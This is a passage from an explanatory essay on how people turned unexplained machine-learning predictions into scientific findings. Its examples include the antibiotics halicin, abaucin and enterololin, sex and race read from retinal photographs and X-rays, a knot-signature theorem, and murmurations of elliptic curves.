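| WuXi anti-tuberculosis library | 9,997 | 200 with the highest scores and 100 with the lowest | 0 |
| Part of the ZINC15 database | 107,349,233 | 23 with high scores and unfamiliar structures | 8 |

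About 5% of the molecules in the training data were active. At that rate, the team would have needed to test around 1,000 molecules to find 51 active ones, so the model saved about nine tests in ten. Its low scores were less informative. The 63 molecules with the lowest scores included two active ones, and 63 chosen at random would have included about three at the same rate. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a molecule is inactive, and the model may have given low scores to antibiotics that look unlike anything in its training data.

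The model ranked halicin 89th, so Stokes and colleagues would have missed it if they had tested only the top 80 molecules. They chose it from the 51 active molecules because it was still in preclinical research, it had little structural similarity to the training molecules, and a second model predicted that it would have low toxicity.

Stokes and colleagues also compared their model with five others. One placed halicin 61st, but the other four placed it between 273rd and 1,987th, too low for anyone to have tested it. They take this as evidence for their kind of network. The comparison is biased, though, because they picked halicin from their own model's top 99. The other models would have produced different lists, and nobody tested whether those contained something as good.

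The WuXi library tested the model on unfamiliar chemistry. The highest score there was about 0.37, compared with about 0.97 in the first library, and none of the 300 molecules the team tested worked. The model at least did not make confident false predictions here.

For the last screen, the team selected molecules with antibiotic-like physical properties from ZINC15, a database of about 1.5 billion molecules. The model scored these 107 million molecules in four days and gave 3,260 of them more than 0.8. The researchers kept only those structurally unlike known antibiotics and could obtain 23. Eight were active against at least one of five species of bacteria, and two were potent against a broad range. Halicin came from the much smaller first screen, although *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* credits it to this screen of more than 100 million molecules.

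### What the operators could have found for themselves

The team could have found halicin without a model by testing every compound in the Drug Repurposing Hub. The Hub is only about 2.4 times as large as the set of 2,560 samples they had just tested with a pipetting robot.

Stokes and colleagues had no reason to pick halicin in particular. Chemists knew it as SU3327, an inhibitor of a human enzyme. The team compared it with known antibiotics using Tanimoto similarity, the number of chemical substructures two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. The closest antibiotic, metronidazole, scored only about 0.21, where 1 means that all the substructures match.

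This may make halicin look stranger than it is. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that metronidazole and another antibiotic, nitrofurantoin, like halicin, have a nitro group on a five-membered ring. A chemist who happened to look at SU3327 might have noticed the resemblance. But halicin was just as potent against *E. coli* with mutations that confer resistance to nitrofurantoin, which suggests that the two drugs work differently.

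There is a stronger case that people could not have found the eight ZINC15 molecules without the model. Laboratory screens can handle a few million molecules at most, so nobody could have tested all 107 million. Each of the eight was easy to test once somebody had a reason to choose it, much as Cole's factors are easy to check by multiplying them.

Nobody followed how the 20 networks produced halicin's score, and the score came without an explanation. The team was confident in halicin because bacteria failed to grow when exposed to it.

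### How halicin kills bacteria

The model had learned only which molecules stop bacterial growth, so its predictions did not explain how halicin does this. Biologists often find an antibiotic's target by growing bacteria with the drug until some become resistant, then looking for the mutated gene. Stokes and colleagues tried this for 30 days, but no resistant *E. coli* appeared. This is encouraging in a drug, but it meant they had no mutated gene to help identify the target.

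They then measured how halicin changed gene activity in the bacteria and found that genes for movement became less active. Earlier research had found the same response in bacteria that were losing the electrochemical gradient across their membranes, which suggested that halicin disrupts this gradient. The gradient has two parts, a difference in acidity and a voltage, and bacteria maintain it by keeping protons at different concentrations on the two sides of the membrane. Cells need the gradient to stay alive even when they are not growing, and halicin also killed bacteria in that state.

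Several experiments pointed to the acidity part:

- Halicin became less potent as the surroundings became more alkaline, as researchers would expect of a compound that disrupts the difference in acidity.
- The team added a dye that collects in the membrane when the voltage rises and glows less as it collects. Bacteria that lose the difference in acidity compensate by raising the voltage, so the glow should fade. It faded at once, and more at higher doses. Polymyxin B, which breaks the membrane open, made the glow brighter.
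- Halicin weakened tetracycline, an antibiotic that needs the difference in acidity to enter the cell. It strengthened kanamycin, which depends mainly on the voltage.

These results support each other well because they depend on different properties of the cell. The next step of the explanation is less certain. Stokes and colleagues suggest that halicin may bind iron before it reaches the membrane, because bacteria exposed to low doses turned up their genes for acquiring iron, and adding iron made halicin more potent.

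Within a single paper, halicin went from an unexplained success to a partly explained one. The experiments help explain how halicin kills bacteria, but not why the network gave it a high score. Nobody showed that the network had detected anything related to proton gradients, and it may have relied on a structural pattern common among molecules that kill bacteria.

### Models that help with the explanation

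The same laboratory repeated the method with *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium for which new drugs are urgently needed. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-guided discovery of an antibiotic targeting Acinetobacter baumannii*, tested about 7,500 molecules and trained a network on the results. According to *Microbial Technologies Enhanced by Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare Applications*, the network then screened 6,680 candidates. This led to abaucin, which acts on *A. baumannii* but few other species. Its narrow range is an advantage because broad-spectrum antibiotics also disturb useful gut bacteria. The mechanism again came from laboratory work, which showed that abaucin interferes with the transport of lipoproteins (proteins with fatty attachments) through a protein called LolE.

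In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Felix Wong and colleagues tried to get part of the explanation from the model itself. When a molecule scores highly, their method searches for a small substructure that the model would still score highly on its own. This substructure, called the "rationale", makes the prediction easier to test, because other molecules that contain it should also tend to work. Chemists can also use it to look for a whole class of antibiotics instead of a single compound.

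The researchers found a new class this way, but a rationale only identifies which part of the molecule raised the score. The evidence about how the compounds work came from elsewhere. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says the team has "pretty strong evidence" that they selectively disrupt the proton gradient in bacteria, much as halicin appears to do.

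In one project, people found the compound and used a model to suggest how it works, the reverse of the usual order. Catacutan, Tu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, tested 10,747 molecules in the laboratory against a type of *E. coli* that affects people with inflammatory bowel disease. They found enterololin, which, like abaucin, has a narrow spectrum. DiffDock, a model of how small molecules bind to proteins, then predicted that enterololin targets LolCDE, a group of proteins that also transports lipoproteins.

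Models like this can give wrong answers with high confidence, as AlphaFold 3 did when it kept placing ATP in binding sites where it no longer fitted. So the team tested the proposal. This time they obtained resistant bacteria, with mutations in *lolC* and *lolE*, genes for two of the proteins in the predicted target. Resistance through such mutations is good evidence that the drug acts on those proteins. Jonathan Stokes, who led the work, told ContagionLive (2025) that researchers cannot assume such models are right, but that having a plausible answer "took the guesswork out of our next steps". Finding out how an antibiotic works can take 18 months to two years or more, according to MIT's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*, but this project took about six months.

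Dillon (2025), in *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD*, reports that the team believes this was the first time AI had correctly predicted how a new antibiotic works. The prediction was not beyond the operators, and a specialist might well have suspected it. The same laboratory had already linked abaucin to LolE, and *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* lists two more compounds, lolamicin and fendiline, that act on the same transport system. DiffDock's prediction was useful because it gave the team a reason to check that system first.

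Other researchers have used models to design antibiotics instead of choosing them from a list. In 2025 a team at MIT used generative models to propose new molecules and synthesised 24 of them. Seven showed selective antibacterial activity, and two became lead compounds. These two work by different mechanisms and reduced gonorrhoea and drug-resistant staphylococcus infections in mice. Screening existing collections could not have found these molecules because they did not exist yet, but people still had to make and test each one.

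### Is this only faster screening?

A sceptic could say that these models speed up the search but add no insight. The halicin model learned which structural patterns are associated with stopping bacterial growth, and people tested the molecules that had those patterns. They could have tested the whole library, so the model only saved them about 6,000 tests.

The model could not explain why halicin works, but that does not mean halicin was not a discovery. The same argument would exclude most classes of antibiotic in use. They came from screening soil microbes for substances that stop other bacteria growing, and the people who did that screening did not need to know how the substances worked.

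Antibiotic discovery had stalled on the choice of what to test, which the objection also treats as a minor matter. Researchers who screen natural products keep rediscovering the same molecules. Large synthetic collections are expensive and chemically limited, and Stokes and colleagues report that high-throughput screening had produced no new clinical antibiotic since it began in the 1980s. Laboratories had already tried testing more molecules, so they had good reason to try choosing molecules better.

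Still, that record is stronger evidence against the old method than for the new one. High-throughput screening also found many molecules that killed bacteria in a dish, but it failed when judged by the drugs that reached patients, and halicin has not reached patients either. AMR.Solutions' *AI based drug discovery chemical vs drugs part 4* (2023) is part of a newsletter series on halicin and abaucin whose title, "Chemicals vs. Drugs", makes the same distinction.

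### How close the compounds are to patients

The original evidence for halicin in living animals comes from small groups of mice. Stokes and colleagues infected wounds on mice with the resistant strain of *A. baumannii* and treated six of the mice with a cream containing halicin. After a day, five had no detectable bacteria, while untreated wounds had about 100 million per gram. In a second experiment, halicin cleared *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe gut infections, from all four treated mice within four days. Metronidazole, a standard treatment, did no better than a dummy treatment. A later study, *In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans*, used infected worms.

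These results do not establish a safe dose for people. A cream on a wound reveals little about a drug's effects in the bloodstream. Halicin was selected partly because a model predicted it would have low toxicity, and that model's training data included only 94 molecules that had proved toxic in clinical trials.

Abaucin controlled a wound infection in mice. Stoked Bio, a company Stokes founded, has licensed enterololin and is adapting it for human use. In October 2025 the researchers expected the compound to be ready for clinical trials within three years.

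## Image models that read sex and race where doctors cannot

Biologists could work out how halicin kills bacteria because the model had led them to a substance they could test. A model that labels a medical image "female" gives its operators much less to investigate. If doctors cannot see the difference between male and female images themselves, they don't know where to start looking for an explanation.

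### Sex, age and heart risk from the back of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The photographs show its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, labelled with facts such as age, sex and blood pressure (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017; published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2018). Like the halicin model, these networks are fixed, and people chose what they should predict.

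On new patients, the model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that, given a retinal photograph of a man and one of a woman, it could identify the man's 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that these photographs revealed a patient's sex.

The other results were weaker. The model's estimates of age were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. It identified smokers with an AUC of 0.71. It predicted heart attacks and other major cardiac events within five years with an AUC of 0.70, about the same as the 0.72 of SCORE, a European risk calculator.

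The model may have predicted cardiac events largely by estimating age, blood pressure, body mass index, sex and smoking status from the photograph, rather than by detecting anything new in the retina. Those five factors together also gave 0.72, and adding the model's prediction raised this only to 0.73. The test included only 105 patients who had a cardiac event, too few for a precise comparison.

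In June 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the sex result. Others have since come close. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians built a model without writing code and reported an AUC of 0.93, although the model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from a different source. In *The German National Cohort*, researchers trained seven kinds of network on a separate population, and all seven predicted age, sex and blood pressure about as well as earlier models had.

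### Race from X-rays and scans

Radiologists widely assumed they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays. For a choice between Black and White, it was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Chest X-ray models also worked well on images from hospitals that had not supplied their training data.

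Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, and point out that people vary more genetically within races than between them. A model must therefore rely on things that happen to go along with the category in its data, which could include anatomy, disease or the way hospitals treat people. The team tested the obvious candidates:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
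| Breast density | Predict race from density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.57 and 0.61 in two datasets |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray, then identify Black patients | 0.96 and 0.94 in two datasets |
| Several factors together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 |

Networks given the images did far better than models given only these factors. They still worked when the bone was hidden, and they did well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

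The researchers then degraded the images. They filtered out the broad shapes and trained networks on the fine texture that remained. The networks still performed well, even on images that the team's own radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. Networks also did better than chance on images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. Performance fell more with noise, which reduced the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and with blur, which reduced it to 0.64–0.72.

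These tests do not fully rule out the simple explanations, because a diagnosis or a body mass index is a crude summary, and an X-ray may contain much finer information about the same disease or body. A model trained on data in which disease was equally common in each group also reached an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may matter more than the other tests suggest, or the balanced data may have contained too few images.

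### Correct answers without reasons

Both results are unusually clear examples of correct but unexplained answers. Anyone can check them against the patient's records in seconds. Doctors have the same image the model received, yet nobody could say what in it led to the answer. Ophthalmologists who studied a retina still could not tell whether it was a man's or a woman's, whereas Fan Hui could work out the purpose of AlphaGo's Move 37 by studying the board.

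The models' answers have little value in themselves, since the records already contain each patient's sex and race. Researchers discovered that the images also contain information about both, but to learn anything about the body from that, they have to find out what in the images indicates them.

Poplin and colleagues first tried heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. They showed three ophthalmologists 100 maps for each prediction without saying what the maps were meant to explain. For sex, the doctors agreed that the optic disc was highlighted in 78% of maps and the blood vessels in 71%. But a map shows only location, so the disc might matter because of its size, its colour or the sharpness of its edge. The team also made the maps with smaller, less accurate networks trained for this purpose, so the model that scored 0.97 may have relied on something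 else.

Heat maps helped even less with race. Gichoya and colleagues found no region that consistently mattered, and when they covered the highlighted areas, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

### What researchers recovered from the retina

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), used such pictures only as a source of ideas. They trained and tested a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, then made heat maps and also altered photographs until the network rated them as strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. The team used these results to form 14 measurable hypotheses, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches.

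They tested all 14 on 100 photographs not used in training, and nine held up. They then tested those nine on 400 more photographs, and five held up again. Men's retinal vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was darker in men.

The second test mattered because the first had exaggerated the differences. On average, men had 44 more junctions than women in the first set, but only 17 more in the second (349 compared with 333). An earlier study by Yamashita and colleagues had compared about 40 measurements on a single dataset without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, about two of 40 comparisons would look significant even if men's and women's eyes were identical.

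A difference of 17 junctions is also small compared with the variation among people of the same sex. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone who compared a man's eye with a woman's and always guessed that the one with more junctions was the man's would be right about 58% of the time.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. After about 15 minutes of training, they tried again.

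| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

AUC measures how often a network would pick the man's eye from a pair, so these scores are roughly comparable with the networks'. Delavari's network had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of test images and 0.73 on another, so people ended up close to it. They were about a third of the way from guessing to the 97% of Poplin's model, which had learned from hundreds of times as many images.

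The training combined a short presentation on the features with 50 practice pairs, and participants learned the right answer after each pair. No group practised without the presentation, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. The two groups scored similarly, which suggests that years of checking retinas for signs of disease did not help.

Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) describes the work as revealing the AI behaviours that distinguish male from female retinas. This goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers tested their hypotheses on eyes and not on the network. They showed that men's and women's retinas differ in five ways, but the network may have relied on other differences. Researchers could test this by changing one feature in a photograph, such as the brightness around the optic disc,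 and seeing whether the prediction changes. In 2024, Lang and colleagues applied a similar method, StylEx, to retinal photographs and chest X-rays. It trains an image generator alongside a classifier and produces pictures of the attributes that matter most to the prediction. But *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review of such methods, notes that StylEx cannot establish causes.

Most of the signal remains unexplained. A 2026 study of Japanese islanders, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still calls the features behind the prediction elusive, and compares them with moves that chess and Go programs recommend for no clear reason. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* used the approach to study disease. It trained networks to predict the sex of patients with retinas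 damaged by diabetes, to learn whether the damage looks different in men and women.

### Part of the race signal comes from how hospitals take X-rays

William Lotter's 2024 study found that technical factors such as view position (the direction in which the X-rays pass through the patient) contribute a great deal to a model's ability to recognise race, according to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026). If a hospital uses one view more often for patients of one race, a model can use the view as a clue.

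Gichoya and colleagues had argued against explanations of this kind. Their models still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. The researchers also assumed that two of their datasets came from hospitals that imaged everyone in the same way. But staff can image patients in different views on the same machine, so these tests would not have removed that clue.

View position explains only part of the signal. Sutariya and Petersen also cite a finding that a model can identify race from an image's histogram, which counts the pixels of each shade and ignores where they are. Gichoya and colleagues had found nothing useful in average brightness, so the clue must lie in the proportions of the shades. Those proportions could reflect the machine's settings, the patient's body or both. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that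 models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which have no X-ray view to detect.

### Biology or artefact

A signal that nobody can explain may come from the body or from the way people collected the data, and the model's accuracy is not enough to tell which. Suppose a hospital X-rays 70% of one group of patients lying down, but only 30% of another. A model that detects only the patient's position would tell the groups apart with an AUC of 0.70. It would do equally well at any hospital with the same percentages, but no better than chance at a hospital that X-rays everyone standing up.

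According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, some models that appeared to recognise COVID-19 had instead learned to identify the institution an image came from, and researchers found the same problem in models for pneumonia. If one hospital treats many more of the sick patients, such a model can score well without learning anything about their lungs.

Testing a model at another hospital can expose an artefact, but only if that hospital does things differently. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested models that predict age, sex and race from heart ultrasound videos. The predictions of age and sex carried over to another institution, but the predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The researchers concluded that the models had inferred race from other known differences between the groups of patients. Gichoya's X-ray models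 did carry over, which suggests that their clues are common to many hospitals, but those clues could still be artefacts of practices the hospitals share.

The retinal sex result is better supported, because Delavari and colleagues measured differences between men's and women's eyes. But those differences explain only part of the accuracy, and artefacts could explain some of the rest. In *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found signs that large retinal models respond to the scale of the image and the position of the retina within it. Their own system classifies eye disease using only blood vessel measurements, which a doctor can inspect. On one public dataset it was right 91.1% of the time, matching RETFound, a large model trained on retinal photographs.

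An artefact would have mattered much less for halicin, because the compound would still have killed the bacteria in the dish even if the network had chosen it for an irrelevant reason. A diagnostic model has to work on patients who have not yet been diagnosed, and one that relies on a hospital's habits may fail without warning when those habits change. This risk makes Dennett's worry about overtrust a practical one, since American regulators had approved 882 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT.

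It is less clear how often diagnostic models use race. Gichoya and colleagues thought they appeared to, because some of the team had previously found that such models missed disease more often in Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen point to later work in which these gaps tended to disappear after researchers accounted for age, sex and differences in disease. In that work, disease models also contained about as much information about race as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that they had learned little or no shortcut based on race.

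Operators can sometimes weaken a suspicious signal without understanding it. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise disease, then tested how well race could be predicted from its internal numbers. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on images from another source, and hardly affected diagnosis. On images from the source of the training data, cropping made no difference. Haoran Zhang, who worked on a related study at MIT, advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough. This may improve accuracy, but the model can also learn patterns specific to that hospital's practices, and testing it on more images from the same hospital would not expose them.

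## Knots and elliptic curves: predictions that led mathematicians to new theorems

Researchers who asked how a model could tell men's retinas from women's found only part of the answer. Mathematicians have done better with two predictions, one about knots and one about elliptic curves. In both cases, people posed the question, a fixed model answered without giving a reason, and people worked out what the answer depended on and proved the theorems. OpenAI's model, by contrast, wrote its own proofs in 2026.

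### Predicting a knot's signature

To a mathematician, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two loops are the same knot if one can bend into the shape of the other without passing through itself. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the loop bends.

Many invariants come from geometry. The space around most knots has exactly one natural geometry of the curved kind called hyperbolic, so its volume and the distances within it are invariants of the knot. The signature, which comes from a different part of mathematics, is a whole number that mathematicians can calculate from a surface whose edge is the knot. It carries information about the knot in four dimensions. According to DeepMind (2021), existing theory did not suggest that the signature was directly related to the geometry.

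Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected anyway that a knot's signature was connected to its geometry. Machine learning researchers from DeepMind worked with three mathematicians, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby at Oxford and Geordie Williamson at Sydney. They collected about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random ones drawn with 80 crossings, and trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On random knots it had not seen, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, and it was never off by more than 2.

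This showed that the geometry contained information about the signature, but the network did not supply a formula. To find out which inputs mattered, the team used attribution, which here means calculating

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over all the knots

Here xᵢ is one of the geometric inputs and L measures how wrong the network's prediction is, so rᵢ is large if a small change in that input changes the error a lot. Three inputs stood out, and a new network given only those three did about as well as the first.

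### The natural slope

All three inputs describe the widest tube that fits around the knot. In hyperbolic geometry the surface of this tube is flat, so one can cut it open and lay it out as a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes once around it. If λ lies along the horizontal axis, one number gives its length, and two more give how far μ extends horizontally and vertically. Mathematicians write those two as a single complex number, whose real part, Re(μ), is the horizontal distance.

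Once the mathematicians knew which three numbers to look at, they combined them into a new invariant, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope is 0 if the parallelogram is a rectangle, and moves away from 0 as the parallelogram leans. For the knot 12a52, λ is 27.7228 and μ is −1.2838 + 0.5145i, so the slope is 27.7228 × (−1.2838) / 1.9128, or about −18.6. The knot's signature is −8. The much simpler stevedore knot has a slope of about 1.8 and a signature of 0. In general, the slope is roughly twice the signature.

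A simple linear model given only the slope was also right 78% of the time. Two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, so this does not prove that the network had calculated the slope. But the mathematicians now had a single, well-defined quantity that predicted the signature as well as the network did. In the retina study, by contrast, people who learned the recovered features still did far worse than the best network.

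### A conjecture that failed

The team first conjectured that there are two constants, c₁ and c₂, such that every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ × vol(K) + c₂

where σ(K) is the signature and vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot. In words, the slope can differ greatly from twice the signature only if the volume is large. Several large datasets supported this. The mathematicians then built 35,870 special knots by joining up the ends of braids, with the aim of breaking the conjecture, and found counterexamples.

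*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains why the inequality fails. When three strands of a knot that run in the same direction are twisted together, each full twist changes the slope by about 9 but twice the signature by only about 8, so the gap between them grows by about 1. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so enough twists will break any inequality of this form. A random sample probably contains few knots with such long twisted stretches, which would explain why the problem had not shown up in millions of examples.

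All that twisting creates a very short loop in the space around the knot. The corrected theorem allows for this by including the injectivity radius, inj(K), which is small when the space outside the tube contains a short loop that cannot shrink to a point. There is a constant c such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

So a large gap needs a large volume or a very short loop. The team's examples show that c must be at least 0.23392, and the team thinks 0.3 may be enough.

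The proof also explains why a knot's geometry approximately determines its signature, so anyone who follows it no longer needs the network. Davies and his three co-authors divide the space around the knot into tetrahedra, and show that they need at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³ of them. They use the tetrahedra to build a surface whose edge is the knot and whose slope along that edge is the even number closest to the natural slope. For any such surface, an older theorem by Gordon and Litherland gives the knot's signature as half of that even number plus a correction, which is small if the surface is simple.

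### Would ordinary statistics have been enough?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that the *Nature* paper overstated the network's role and that the popular press exaggerated it wildly. He divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two, predicting the signature and identifying the three important inputs. People chose the invariants, invented the slope, thought to look for counterexamples and proved the theorem. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have sufficed, because the network, which had 200,000 internal numbers, took only a dozen inputs, and only three of those mattered.

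Davis seems right that the project did not need a neural network. A straight-line fit to the original inputs might have missed the pattern, since the slope formula multiplies and divides them, but other standard methods can handle that, so mathematicians could plausibly have found the theorem with them. Still, nobody had found the relationship, although topologists had studied both kinds of invariant intensively. Part of the reason may be that KnotInfo, a public table of knots, listed the real part of μ without its sign, so it did not show which way the parallelogram leans.

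Davis gives the network more credit for the other main result in the *Nature* paper, which concerns Bruhat intervals, graphs that describe how two rearrangements of a list are related. With nine items, such a graph can have 362,880 points. For 40 years mathematicians had conjectured that the graph alone determines a certain polynomial associated with the same two rearrangements, but the graphs were too large for anyone to build intuition about them. A network learned to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the graph. Attribution then showed that one type of connection appeared unusually often in the parts of the graph that mattered to the prediction, which the team had not expected. They thought about why and found a way to split every graph into two parts from which they could calculate the polynomial. They proved that one such split works and conjectured that every split of this kind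 does, which would settle the old conjecture. The new conjecture held for all of the roughly three million graphs they checked for lists of up to seven items.

Davis also objects to the claim that the networks guided mathematicians' intuition. He thinks people grasp a result intuitively when it makes sense to them without step-by-step reasoning, whereas they learn from a network only that a pattern holds in a certain percentage of cases and depends mostly on certain features. Williamson (2023), in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, defends a broader use of the word. He argues that deep learning is most useful for the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might lie. Both descriptions fit the knot project, where the network helped mathematicians decide where to look and they came to understand the result by proving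 it.

### Ranks of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists want to know how many solutions are rational, meaning that x and y are whole numbers or fractions. A curve's rank is 0 if it has finitely many rational solutions, and a positive whole number if it has infinitely many. The example above has rank 1, while y² + y = x³ + x² + x has rank 0 and only two rational solutions. No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every elliptic curve.

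It is much easier to count solutions modulo a prime p, where x and y run from 0 to p − 1 and the two sides of the equation only need to leave the same remainder on division by p. For y² + y = x³ − x and p = 3, the right side leaves remainder 0 for every x, and the left side leaves remainder 0 when y is 0 or 2. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 solutions. A typical count is about p, so mathematicians record the difference:

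a_p = p − number of solutions

Here a₃ = 3 − 6 = −3. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions, which makes a_p negative. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, is a precise statement of this link between the counts and the rank.

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver asked whether a model could predict the rank from a list of a_p values. They used logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, which multiplies each a_p by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 0.961, and rank 1 from rank 2 with 0.999, using 20,000 curves of each rank.

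### Averaging the curves

The model's success meant that the lists of a_p values must be distributed differently for different ranks. He, Lee, Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov first looked for the centre of each distribution by averaging a_p over many curves, one prime at a time. They published the result in *Murmurations of elliptic curves* (2022).

They grouped the curves by conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, and by whether the rank is even or odd. Curves with identical a_p values count once. There are 190 odd-rank entries with conductors between 200 and 400. Their values of a₁₃ add up to −430, so the average is −430/190 = −2.263. Their values of a₅₃ add up to 286, so the average is 286/190 = 1.505. The same calculation for other primes, and for the 256 even-rank entries, gives:

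| Prime | Average a_p, even rank | Average a_p, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.266 | −0.605 |
| 13 | 0.770 | −2.263 |
| 29 | 0.039 | −0.974 |
| 53 | −1.484 | 1.505 |
| 67 | −1.648 | 0.316 |
| 83 | 0.031 | −0.189 |
| 97 | 0.703 | −1.789 |

The two columns swap signs and then swap back, whereas the odd-rank averages would stay negative if those curves simply had more solutions. This pattern isn't visible in a single curve, because its a₅₃ can lie anywhere from −14 to 14. With larger conductors the averages trace clear waves, which the team called murmurations because they resembled flocks of starlings. The waves also keep their shape. When He and colleagues compared conductors of 5,000–10,000, 10,000–20,000 and 20,000–40,000, and stretched the graphs to the same width, the peaks and crossings lined up, although the three groups had no curves in common.

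A more powerful model might have made the discovery harder. Number theorists already knew that Mestre–Nagao sums, which are certain weighted totals of a_p, predict rank well, and He and colleagues say that these sums dominate what more advanced attribution methods detect. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes later work which found that a neural network that predicts rank learns both the sums and the murmurations, and that the balance between them shifts during training.

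### Zubrilina's proof and what remains open

Andrew Sutherland calculated the same averages for other families of mathematical objects and noticed that they seemed to approach a continuous curve that depends only on the ratio of the prime to the conductor. Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, proved this for a family of modular forms, which are highly symmetrical functions with their own coefficients. Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a matching modular form whose coefficients at the primes equal the curve's a_p, with rare exceptions that depend on how one counts. The form's level corresponds to the curve's conductor, and its root number, +1 or −1, corresponds to even or odd rank.

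Zubrilina multiplied each form's coefficient at p by its root number and averaged over forms with levels close to N, using only levels that no square greater than 1 divides. For forms of weight 2, the kind that match elliptic curves, the average approaches

M(y) = α Σ ν(r)√(4y − r²) + β√y − γy

as p and N grow with the ratio y = p/N fixed. The sum runs over whole numbers r from 1 to 2√y, ν(r) depends on the primes that divide r, and α, β and γ are positive constants. While y is below 1/4 the sum is empty. The average starts out positive because √y is much larger than y for small y, but the last term catches up, and the average reaches zero at about y = 0.21. New terms join the sum at y = 1/4, 1, 9/4 and so on, and each pushes the average up again.

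The proof uses a trace formula to rewrite a sum over all the forms of one level in terms of class numbers. Class numbers count essentially different quadratic expressions. Number theorists know how to average them, so they can explain where the waves come from in this family.

Zubrilina's proof, published in a leading journal in 2025, had gaps. Nelson, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *On murmurations*, found that it omitted a factor from a sum. The factor equals 1 for weight 2 but matters for higher weights. They repaired the proof, and her theorem stands. They also proved one of her later results without the Riemann Hypothesis, which she had assumed.

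Others have extended the work. Bober, Booker and colleagues (*Murmurations of modular forms in the weight aspect*, 2023) proved, assuming a generalised Riemann Hypothesis, that murmurations occur when the level is 1 and the weight grows. Burrin, Kuperberg and colleagues (*Murmurations in the depth aspect*, 2026) calculated the curve for levels that are powers of a prime. Martin (*Variations on murmurations*, 2025) lists several more families.

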